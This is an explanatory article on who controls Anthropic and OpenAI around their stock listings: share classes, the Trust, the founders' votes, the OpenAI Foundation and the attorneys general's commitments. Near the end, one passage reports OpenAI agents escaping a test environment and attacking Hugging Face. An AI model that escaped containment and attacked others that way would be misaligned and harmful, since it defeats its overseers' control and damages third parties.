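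In October 2026 loops came to a similar view after reading the charter Anthropic had amended a few weeks earlier. Under that charter, Class T stock could turn into ordinary stock only if the Trust and supermajorities of other classes agreed. The charter gave the other shareholders no way to override the Trust, so loops concluded that any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement.

On 22 October, the Wall Street Journal still called the Trust opaque, in an article that appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Anthropic's executives were already courting stock market investors, who could not read the rules of the body that would choose most of the board. Four days later, Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its Form S-1, as Rijo reported. The complaint about secrecy was fair for three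 years, until the listing made these agreements public.

### Five classes of stock

The founders' special share is much newer than the Trust. In August 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic wanted to help insulate its founders from outside shareholders. Its leaders had never had extra votes. The following month Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve extra votes for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Palantir, a data-analysis company, had given its founders a special class of shares when it listed in 2020.

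The Form S-1 of 26 October set out five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, the founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
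| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The general vote, in which the Trust has no part, elects the three directors the Trust doesn't choose and decides nearly everything else put to shareholders. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the Trust's board majority to the founders' 50.1% as if both were percentages of the same vote. Neither gives its holder full control of the company.

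Class N stock generally becomes Class A when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake on the market, the buyers would get votes that Amazon never had, but those votes would come out of the same 49.9%. Votes for any new Class A shares would too, so Anthropic can keep selling shares to the public indefinitely without reducing the founders' voting power.

Class E is the oddest of the five classes. Employees can't earn anything from it and, according to Rijo, lose it if they join a competitor.

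### How the founders' 50.1% works

The founders would win by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every Class A vote went against them. Their actual margin would be wider, because they also own Class A stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each. Together that is roughly a tenth of all the stock, so the seven founders would have about 55% of the vote even if every other shareholder opposed them. In the filing, Anthropic tells buyers of Class A stock that they generally can't change the result of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

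This also makes the published results of shareholder votes misleading. If the founders support a proposal and 60% of the Class A votes oppose it, the opponents have 60% of 49.9%, or 29.9% of the total, and the proposal passes with about 70% in favour. To see what the other shareholders think, readers have to subtract the founders' votes first. An official count of 30% against a director would mean that a clear majority of Class A votes opposed that director.

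A majority of the founders decides how the Class F share votes, so four are enough while all seven are in the Founder LLC. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A vote. A 55–45 result among Class A shares then becomes a 55–45 result overall. This is the only case in which the other shareholders could defeat some of the founders, and it should be rare. Seven people can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains, but six can, so a tie becomes more likely after the first founder leaves.

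Even then, the founders' own Class A shares would count in the split, and some shares they don't own probably would too. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among the exhibits that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities. These votes could matter a lot when the founders are divided, but they hardly matter otherwise.

The Class F share lapses once the number of founders in the Founder LLC has stayed below three for 90 days. Five of the seven would have to leave first. As founders leave, fewer of them are needed for control, and if only three were left, two could direct a majority of the general vote. The share has no expiry date, so it could last for decades.

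The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their vote, and they have promised to make it smaller still. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares come to about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 16.9 billion. The founders' 1.68 billion shares are then just under 10%:

| | The founders' combined stake in the company | Their Class F vote |
|---|---|---|
| Now | about 10% | 50.1% |
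| After each gives away 80% of their shares | about 2% | 50.1% |
| If each gave away 98% | about 0.2% | 50.1% |

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, so the seven pledges total about $112 billion. According to Lichtenberg, a founder would still have a say over the Class F share at the 98% level shown in the last row.

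The pledges make personal greed a less convincing explanation for a founder's decisions, but the founders still have a reason to care about the share price. A founder who wants to fund vaccines or safety research can give more if the stock goes up, and could rush a product for that reason.

Anthropic has made a similar promise as a company. On 18 October it announced a Public Benefit Fund that would receive 5% of its shares, to donate to nonprofits or support Anthropic's mission in other ways. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), a machine-written news analysis, noted that the announcement left open who would govern the fund and how Anthropic would measure the further 2% steps it had promised. The fund's 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. They are Class N shares, so whoever runs the fund gains no say over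 the company. If the fund gave some of them to an independent charity, they would generally become Class A shares, which the charity could vote, again within the 49.9%.

### Seven seats and an employee vote

Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the investors who held voting preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi. The general vote now decides all three seats, so the venture investors have lost control of their seat to the founders.

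The Trust's four seats formally outnumber these three, but the Trust has rarely had all four filled. It appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on 14 April 2026. Another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and in early October loops found that seat still empty. The other two seats belonged to Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. That left three directors on each side. The charter then in force gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding vote in a tie, unless a conflict of interest ruled it out. So for at least four months the Trust lacked a majority on the board, though the trustees could have secured one at any time by filling the empty seat.

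Directors chosen by the Trust don't take orders from it. Bilanz says the Trust can block important decisions, while Popular AI notes that the Form S-1 gives it no authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be true if the Trust blocks decisions through the board. The trustees can choose directors who will vote against a release and replace directors who won't, but they can't stop the release themselves.

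Anthropic is also a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. Reuters, in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, attributes this status to the independent Trust's power over the board rather than to the founders' share. One exemption lets a company go without a fully independent nominating committee, which vets board candidates. Anthropic uses it to give a seat on that committee to Daniela Amodei, a founder who is also its president and board chair.

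The Class E stock makes her place on the committee more important. Anthropic says only, on the cover of its filing, that this stock carries a vote on "certain limited matters", and Popular AI's summary mentions "specified protections". One of those matters appears to be a check on the Trust's choice of one designated director among its four. If the nominating committee refuses that choice, the employees vote on it.

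Mowshowitz concluded in October that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and a check of this kind would explain how. The Founder LLC fills three of the board's seven seats. If the committee turned down the Trust's candidate and the employees then backed someone the founders preferred, the founders would have a fourth ally and a majority. If the employees only rejected the candidate and the seat stayed empty, the board would be back to three against three, and the founders' side would still win if the listed company has kept the chief executive's deciding vote.

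So Mowshowitz is plausibly right about votes on the board. But that route is available only when the designated seat comes up, and it requires a committee willing to confront the Trust. The Trust can also generally remove the directors it elects, according to the cover of the filing, so the trustees could dismiss a director who kept siding with the founders unless the designated seat is an exception. Either way, the Trust would still have its other three directors and its Class T share.

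The employees' vote is hard to predict. They work for the founders, and many own stock that might fall if the Trust's candidate were known for wanting slower releases. But quite a few joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and a founder who tried to block a safety-minded director might lose the vote badly. In that case the check could even help the Trust, because it would be awkward to ignore a candidate the staff had endorsed.

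### Changing or ending the Trust

The obvious way to take away the Trust's right to elect directors, rather than just outvote them, would be to amend the charter. The board would have to propose the amendment, and the Trust elects most of the board. The founders could then win the general shareholder vote alone, but Delaware law also gives a class of stock its own vote on any amendment that would make its rights worse. The Trust holds all of Class T, so it could block the amendment. A merger might avoid that separate vote, depending on how the charter is worded, but it would also need the board's approval first.

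The other way is the supermajority vote that Anthropic described in 2023. Critics in 2024 feared that stockholders would override the Trust to protect their returns. Outside stockholders can't do that alone while the founders' new Class F share exists, because it limits them to at most 49.9% of the general vote, which is less than a supermajority.

The founders are in a much better position. If the old 85% threshold applied and the Class F share counted towards it, they would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9%, about 70% of the Class A vote. That is less than the 85% they would have needed when everyone's votes carried the same weight, and their own Class A stock would supply some of it. The drafters could have prevented this by leaving Class F out of the count, as the older charter left out the Trust's stock. The Trust's independence therefore depends more on whether the trust agreement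 still has a supermajority route, and whether Class F counts in it, than on anything about the employees.

Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share ceasing to exist or passing to someone else. KSL quotes the company as saying that such provisions "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the new holder were not bound by the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit terms. This protection is weak because the balancing duty gives directors so much discretion that someone who could replace four of them could easily find four who would strike the balance differently.

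For now, Anthropic can drop its PBC status only if the board proposes it and the founders vote for it. The Trust and the founders can therefore each protect the mission from the other, but either can also block a reform the other considers urgent.

### The argument over founder control

Anthropic argues that the Class F share protects the mission from people who might own the stock for only a few weeks. A fund that dislikes a delayed release can sell its shares or complain, but it can't replace a director. The share also blocks a hostile takeover, and KSL connects such protection with Anthropic's long-standing concern that authoritarians could gain control of AI. In its filing, the company calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

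Large investors have fought unequal voting rights for years. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include many American pension funds, wants such arrangements to end within seven years of a listing. The usual objection is that people who control a company without owning much of it don't bear the cost of their mistakes. At Anthropic, a decision that took 1% off the company's first-day value of $1.75 trillion would cost shareholders $17.5 billion. The founders would bear about $1.7 billion of that now, and about $350 million once they had honoured their pledges.

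For a company with Anthropic's mission, this objection partly counts in the founders' favour. Because their stake is small, they lose less money if they accept a lower share price for the sake of safety, which the structure is supposed to allow. But they also lose less if they take a reckless gamble and it fails. The arrangement removes market discipline and relies on the founders' judgement instead.

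Investors have bought such stock anyway. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 41% of companies listing in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the better returns, since investors are so eager to buy into the most promising companies that their founders can insist on keeping control. Shareholder returns also don't measure whether a company kept its mission.

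Another objection is that nobody can remove people who turn out to be wrong. The law professor Jesse Fried raised it about the independent board that guarded the social mission of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, under its owner Unilever. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the board's members could do as they liked, however much it hurt Unilever, and that "they couldn't easily be removed". The objection applies to both of Anthropic's controlling bodies. Shareholders can't take the Class F share away from the founders, and they have no say over the trustees, who elect their own successors.

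The founders can keep their votes, but they can't be sure of keeping their jobs. The board can dismiss the chief executive, so four directors from the Trust could remove Dario Amodei at any time. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg's shares decide the election of every director. If Amodei were dismissed, the founders could still keep him on the board through the general vote, and the staff might revolt. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, according to Fortune, and the board had to take him back. The Trust has never tried anything like this, so nobody knows whether it could remove a chief executive in practice.

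Critics who care about safety are concerned for a different reason than the pension funds. The Class F share lets the founders defeat a resolution asking Anthropic to publish more of its safety tests as easily as one asking for faster releases, even if every outside shareholder supports it. The share therefore helps safety only if the founders are more careful than the outside shareholders. That may well be true today, since most shareholders bought the stock to make money. But the founders also believe that Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to have any influence, and this belief can lead to the same decisions as a desire for profit.

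### The trustees, and what happens after the founders

If enough of the founders leave and the Class F share lapses, the public shareholders will control the general vote. They won't control the board, because the Class T share has no expiry date and the Trust will still elect most of the directors. As a further obstacle, the board will then split into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms and only some of the seats up for election each year. On a board of seven, nobody could win a majority in a single annual election, even if the Trust no longer existed. Most large American companies have abandoned this system because it makes them slow to respond to shareholders, and now elect every director annually.

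Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that point but describes it as a good governance body, not an AI safety body. The current membership supports that description. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was previously a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. Anthropic (2026) highlighted his research on financial crises and banks' role in them. The newest trustee is the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported the appointment five days before the filing and expected the listing to put growing pressure on the company's governance.

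All four trustees are accomplished, but none made their name in AI safety. Stubbs, who has advised the government on national security as part of the scientific group JASON, is probably the best placed to judge technical evidence, and Fontaine has worked on what AI means for security. The first group of trustees, by contrast, included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, who had worked on AI risk. Both had left by the middle of 2024. On the cover of its filing, Anthropic still lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it intends the trustees to have.

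The Trust's lack of specialists would matter less if it had chosen specialists as directors, since its job is to choose directors and not to read test results. When Anthropic filed, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has relevant knowledge of bringing dangerous products to market under supervision, but neither of them is an AI safety researcher. Most of the people in Anthropic's structure who could recognize a weak safety argument from the technical details are the founders and their staff, whose arguments the Trust and its directors are supposed to check. One of the Trust's five seats was empty in late October, so the Trust could appoint a specialist without asking anyone to leave.

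## Who would control OpenAI if its shares traded

OpenAI gives a single body the power that Anthropic divides between the Trust and the founders. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the company whose shares the public would buy. Unlike the Trust, the Foundation has a financial stake in the share price, because it owns roughly $190 billion of the company's stock. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI has not published its Form S-1, so any account of how a listed OpenAI would work is a forecast based on its current structure.

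### How the nonprofit came to own ordinary stock

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns at up to 100 times their money. Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit would also decide what to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things as well as people can, if the company ever built it.

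In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement. A public benefit corporation would run the business alone, and the nonprofit would become a charity for health care, education and science. Critics, including former employees, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It completed the recapitalization, an exchange of the old ownership rights for new ones, on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object.

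When OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, it kept the power to choose the company's directors but gave up its special say over AGI and its claim to profits above the caps on investors' returns. Investors wanted the caps removed. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that OpenAI had told California's attorney general that many potential investors stayed away because of the nonprofit structure. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment as the restructuring went through. OpenAI was still private at the time, so public shareholders would be joining a company that had already changed its structure to suit investors.

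### Control and ownership in separate shares

The Foundation controls the company through OpenAI's Class N stock. Anthropic's Class N stock is unrelated and has no vote. According to OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), as long as the Foundation holds OpenAI's Class N stock, its board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, merge, sell major assets, issue more Class N stock, or create most other kinds of stock that can vote for directors.

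Ordinary shareholders can't elect OpenAI's directors, but they can remove some of them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of former OpenAI staff and legal advocates, cites a clause in the company's charter that lets a two-thirds vote of shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine. Shareholders could therefore remove a director who kept delaying products, but the Foundation would choose the replacement. Anthropic's public shareholders lack even this power, because the founders can outvote them.

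Besides its Class N shares, the Foundation owns ordinary stock. At the recapitalization, this was a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that if OpenAI issued new shares for all of that money, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, or about $190 billion. A June WIRED report, *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic*, put the stake at roughly 25%, worth more than $200 billion. The prospectus will have to give the exact figure.

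The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it pays more the higher the price is above that mark. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) summarizes a tax filing that gives the best indication of its value. The filing valued the Foundation's stock at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion.

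### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

People harmed by an ordinary PBC can't sue its directors for giving too little weight to the public's interests. At OpenAI, two elected attorneys general can act for them, at least against the Foundation. Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's stated beneficiary is all of humanity. Rob Bonta of California supervises charities with assets in that state.

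The California and Delaware attorneys general secured about twenty commitments from OpenAI. The California agreement and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describe them in similar terms. Not For Private Gain checked each commitment in September 2026, and campaigners published another review, *OpenAI Report Card*, in the autumn.

| What OpenAI promised | What had come out by autumn 2026 |
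|---|---|
| On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission | The charter contains the rule, but OpenAI has not explained what counts as such an issue |
| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The committee had formally requested two delays by May |
| Within a year, someone besides the committee's chair serves only on the Foundation's board | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September |
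| Most of the company's directors are independent | The company's own board decides who qualifies |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | The contract is private |
| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | No report yet in September, shortly before the first was due |
| The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | No sign of any such plan |

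OpenAI's rule on safety decisions goes well beyond the balancing duty in Delaware law. The board of an ordinary public benefit corporation may protect the share price by refusing its safety staff six more weeks of tests, but OpenAI's board would break the company's charter if it did so.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, it covers only "safety and security issues", and neither agreement defines the limits of that term. It clearly covers skipping a round of tests. It probably doesn't cover lobbying against a safety law, an omission that Not For Private Gain criticizes. Whether it covers a launch date could depend on how the executives present the decision to the board. Second, the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity can justify speed as well as caution, as can Anthropic's stated benefit.

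### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract is supposed to give it the right to approve what the company does on safety and security. The committee can demand safeguards or stop a release even when the model is below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's rules. Its chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, isn't a director of the company, but he may attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as the directors.

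The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more data before a final review. He said that nobody had pushed back. He didn't say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what it had found. OpenAI was a private company at the time, so the delays couldn't affect a public share price.

The committee's ability to keep up with the company is more doubtful. Its members are part-time directors, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is an odd description of a body that makes the final decision on releases. He may only have been speaking carelessly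 about where the researchers work, but the committee also depends on those researchers for nearly everything it knows.

The contract that gives the committee its approval right is private, and so is the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the approval right covers, for example, a model that OpenAI uses internally but doesn't sell.

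### What a listing would trigger

Neither attorney general's published terms mention a listing. An IPO of a minority of the company's stock wouldn't normally count as a change of control, so the Foundation might not have to notify California. But it may have to approve the sale in writing. The California agreement requires the Foundation's approval for new stock that carries a vote on the election of directors, except Class B stock issued to pay for an acquisition. That exception makes sense only if OpenAI treats Class B as voting stock, perhaps because of the removal vote. If it does, selling Class B to the public would need the Foundation's approval.

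If the Foundation decided to weaken its own Class N rights, it would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice. The attorney general could hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the plan, but could not veto it. To stop it, the attorney general would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court, and three weeks is little time to prepare a case against one of the world's most valuable companies.

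The agreement also lets the Foundation's board give up the Class N stock entirely. The list of events that require notice covers charter amendments but doesn't mention a surrender of the shares. A surrender would probably count as a change of control, since the Foundation would lose its power over the board, but the drafters could have removed the doubt by listing it.

If OpenAI listed its shares, it would probably be a controlled company, because the Foundation has the sole power to appoint its directors. The stock exchange would then let it put insiders on its nominating committee, as Anthropic has done. But OpenAI has promised California that its audit, pay and nominating committees will consist only of independent directors, and it would have to keep that promise whatever the exchange allowed.

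OpenAI also agreed that the company would follow the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. Public shareholders would therefore be buying into a company that has pledged to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter is separate from the certificate of incorporation, which doesn't include the pledge, and OpenAI hasn't explained how it would carry the pledge out.

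### If the Foundation sold its stock

The Foundation's Class N stock does not depend on its ordinary shares, so the Foundation could sell every ordinary share and still appoint the whole board. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, present this as a risk for investors, who would own a company run by a body with no money invested in it and a legal duty to put its mission above the share price.

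Selling the Foundation's OpenAI shares might improve safety. If the Foundation held its $190 billion in bonds and other companies' shares, it could halt a release without shrinking its own grants. A listing would make such a sale practical, because the stock market can absorb far more stock than private buyers can. Even so, the Foundation would need years to sell more than a fifth of OpenAI without driving the price down, and during those years it would have a stronger reason than ever to avoid bad news. It would also keep a financial interest in the share price until it had disposed of the warrant.

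The sale would weaken the Foundation's grip a little, because its ordinary shares help to protect the directors it appoints. The other shareholders need two-thirds of all the stock to remove a director. If the Foundation votes against them, they have to find that two-thirds among themselves:

| The Foundation's share of the stock | Support needed among all other stock |
|---|---|
| 26% (October 2025) | 90% |
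| 22.3% (estimate after March 2026) | 86% |
| 10% | 74% |
| None | 67% |

These figures are based on all shares, including those whose owners don't vote. Many small investors never vote, so the real hurdle would be higher.

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI at the recapitalization, and would hold about 23% now if the March round diluted it in the same way and it hasn't bought or sold shares since. Together, the Foundation and Microsoft would then hold 45% of the stock, enough to block the removal of a director. If the Foundation sold all its shares to the public, Microsoft couldn't block a removal alone.

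### If new shares diluted the Foundation's stake

If OpenAI raised $60 billion in an IPO that valued it at $1 trillion, the figures Reuters reported in 2025, new investors would own 6% and the Foundation's stake would drop from 22.3% to 21%. That stake would still be worth about $210 billion, because the money raised would increase the company's value from $940 billion to $1 trillion.

The Foundation would also keep its power to appoint directors, because that power comes with the Class N stock and OpenAI can't issue more of it without the Foundation's consent. To remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, the other shareholders would need 84% support instead of 86%. OpenAI would have to repeat an offering of that size about thirteen times before the Foundation's stake fell below 10%. Dilution is therefore a poor reason to worry about control. It matters more financially, because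 the Foundation would gain less from the company's later growth with a 21% stake than with 26%.

### If a safety delay hurt the share price

A 1% fall in OpenAI's value costs the Foundation about $1.9 billion. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. Over eight months of 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing. A delay that cut the share price by 5% would cost it more than nine times that amount. It has also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

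Formally, the Foundation's directors can't let the Foundation's financial stake in the company affect a safety decision. They owe their duty to the mission and the public, and when they sit as directors of the company, they may not consider stockholders' financial interests. That includes the Foundation's own interests as a stockholder, because the rule has no exception for charities.

But a director could see the grants as part of the mission. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that both the business and the Foundation would advance the mission, and that a more successful company would leave the Foundation with more to give. A director could then easily conclude that a delay takes money away from medical research. The plain wording of the rule forbids that reasoning, but it would be hard to detect because the director could truthfully say that the decision was best for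 humanity.

The Foundation also doesn't need to sell most of its stock soon, so a six-week dip in the share price would hardly matter to it. The conflict becomes serious if investors take the delay as a sign that OpenAI has fallen behind for good. A disaster caused by one of OpenAI's models would hurt the stock far more than a delay, which gives the Foundation some financial reason for caution.

The warrant distorts the Foundation's incentives more than ordinary stock does, because it rewards bets that succeed spectacularly and costs the Foundation nothing extra when they fail. If OpenAI's share price were certain to rise ninefold, the warrant would pay nothing. If the company instead took a gamble with an even chance of an eighteenfold rise and an even chance of ruin, ordinary stock would have the same average result, but the warrant would pay out half the time. Not For Private Gain raises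 the concern that the warrant will make the Foundation favour speed.

Anthropic's Trust has none of these problems, because it has no financial stake and no grants to fund. But the Foundation has money, which the Trust lacks. It could pay a hundred specialists a million dollars each to check OpenAI's safety work, at a yearly cost of about 0.05% of its assets. A rich overseer that did this might be better than a disinterested one that relied on the company's own account. As far as outsiders can tell, the Foundation has not yet paid for this expertise, though its large stake already gives it a conflict of interest.

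### The same people on both boards

The power to replace the company's directors means little if the people who hold it would have to replace themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. His claim was overstated even then, since the nonprofit's board had briefly dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and Kolter's later testimony about two delayed models is further evidence against it. But both delays came from a committee whose chair sits only on the Foundation's board, so they don't show that the other directors would overrule themselves.

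OpenAI defends the overlap as deliberate, saying that shared directors keep the mission and commercial success moving together and "avoid fragmented governance". When the news site CalMatters asked what safeguards would protect the Foundation's independence, OpenAI did not respond, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The California agreement does require directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training on their separate duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps to give.

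Christiano's appointment improved the Foundation's board more than his single vote would indicate. He is a former Anthropic trustee and the kind of AI safety specialist that the Trust now lacks. But he and Kolter have two of the eleven votes. To win a majority against the company's wishes, they would need votes from four people who also sit on the company's board.

OpenAI may also have met this promise in a weaker form than California intended. The agreement called for a "current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI itself said a second director would leave the company's board. OpenAI appointed a newcomer instead, so nobody had to leave. OpenAI has clearly met Delaware's condition, which required only two directors who weren't on both boards.

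The directors' business interests are a separate problem. Six of the ten directors on the Foundation's board in September had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, a large customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, each run a bank that buys from OpenAI. Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. *Our structure* lists every director it names except Altman as independent. The agreement allows this because it automatically bars only employees and managers from counting as independent and lets the company's board judge other relationships.

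Altman has become harder to remove. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) relays an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Elon Musk. Under the October 2025 bylaws, two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors must agree to dismiss the chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. With eight non-employee directors, dismissal would take six votes, so three directors could block it. The Foundation could overcome a block by replacing directors first, but largely the same people would have to vote for that.

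### Whether the charity got fair value

The recapitalization replaced the Foundation's claim on very large future profits with ordinary stock. Mowshowitz has called it the greatest theft in human history, as Obsolete recounts, and argues that control alone should have been worth 20% to 40% of the company. The argument about control is the weaker half of the complaint, because the Foundation didn't sell its control outright. It still appoints the directors and can stop a release, but it gave up the mission's priority in every decision that isn't about safety.

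The complaint about the profit caps is stronger. Press reports from 2023 put the nonprofit's direct stake in the old subsidiary at about 2%, plus everything above the caps. If OpenAI's value had stayed at about $500 billion, where it was at the recapitalization, and investors' returns had never reached the caps, that 2% would have been worth $10 billion. In that case, the Foundation made an excellent trade by getting $130 billion instead.

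If OpenAI built AGI and captured much of its value, the trade would look terrible for the nonprofit. Obsolete cites a scenario, based on the economist Anton Korinek's models, in which the company is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, the overwhelming majority of that would have gone to the nonprofit. If that meant 90%, the nonprofit would have had about $27.8 trillion, compared with about $8 trillion from a 26% stake.

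With only these two outcomes, and leaving out the warrant, the Foundation lost by the exchange if the chance of the AGI scenario was higher than about 0.6%. If the warrant raised its share in that scenario to half the company, the threshold would be about 1%. OpenAI's leaders clearly think AGI is more likely than that. This crude calculation ignores everything between the two outcomes and assumes that a dollar would do as much good in a world with AGI as it does now, which OpenAI has told investors might not be true.

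Altman gave OpenAI's reply in May 2025, writing that capped profits made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". On this view, with several rivals, no company would earn enough for the caps to matter much. *Obsolete* answers that investors wouldn't have fought to remove caps they never expected to reach. Both arguments can be partly right, since even a small chance of earning trillions is worth fighting over.

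Accounts also differ on who checked the price. Aguilar and Bracy say that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation had received fair value. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers counselled the Foundation's board, which approved the terms unanimously. Delaware's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. So the Foundation had outside advice on the price, but the advisers' valuations and the terms of the warrant are not public.

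People who buy the stock could lose money over this dispute. Aguilar and Bracy argue that a court or a regulator could still order OpenAI to give the Foundation more equity. If OpenAI issued enough new shares to raise the Foundation's stake from 22.3% to 30%, every other shareholder's stake would shrink by about a tenth. California also has some room to object, because its promise not to oppose the deal depends on OpenAI having told it everything material and on the terms having been financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

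### California's investigation and Musk's lawsuit

In July 2026 Aguilar and Bracy wrote that California's attorney general had answered their public records request by confirming an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. A month earlier, the same office had refused to give WIRED its recent communications with the company, citing laws that protect investigative and certain other files. The office did not disclose the investigation's subject in either response, so it is unclear whether it concerns the promises of 2025.

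California has been more open about its inquiry into OpenAI's agents, which escaped from a test environment in the summer and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attorney general's office announced the inquiry that September. OpenAI has said that its Safety and Security Committee will oversee the company's own inquiry into the attack. OpenAI has also asked California's governor for stronger safety rules, including independent audits. In 2025, Taylor wrote about OpenAI's broader dealings with the attorneys general, saying that the company had made several changes at their request and was better for those changes.

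The attorneys general could sue if the Foundation's directors kept a company board that was undermining the mission, or if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". A listing might make both attorneys general more reluctant to sue, because pension funds in their states would probably own OpenAI stock, and a lawsuit that sharply lowered its price would hurt the voters who elect them.

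Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, tried to get a court to act instead. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed the founding mission by turning a charity into a money-making business. He wanted Altman replaced and up to $180 billion paid to the nonprofit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026). OpenAI replied that Musk was taking revenge on a rival. Altman testified that he had not betrayed the mission and that Musk had wanted control, DW (2026) reported.

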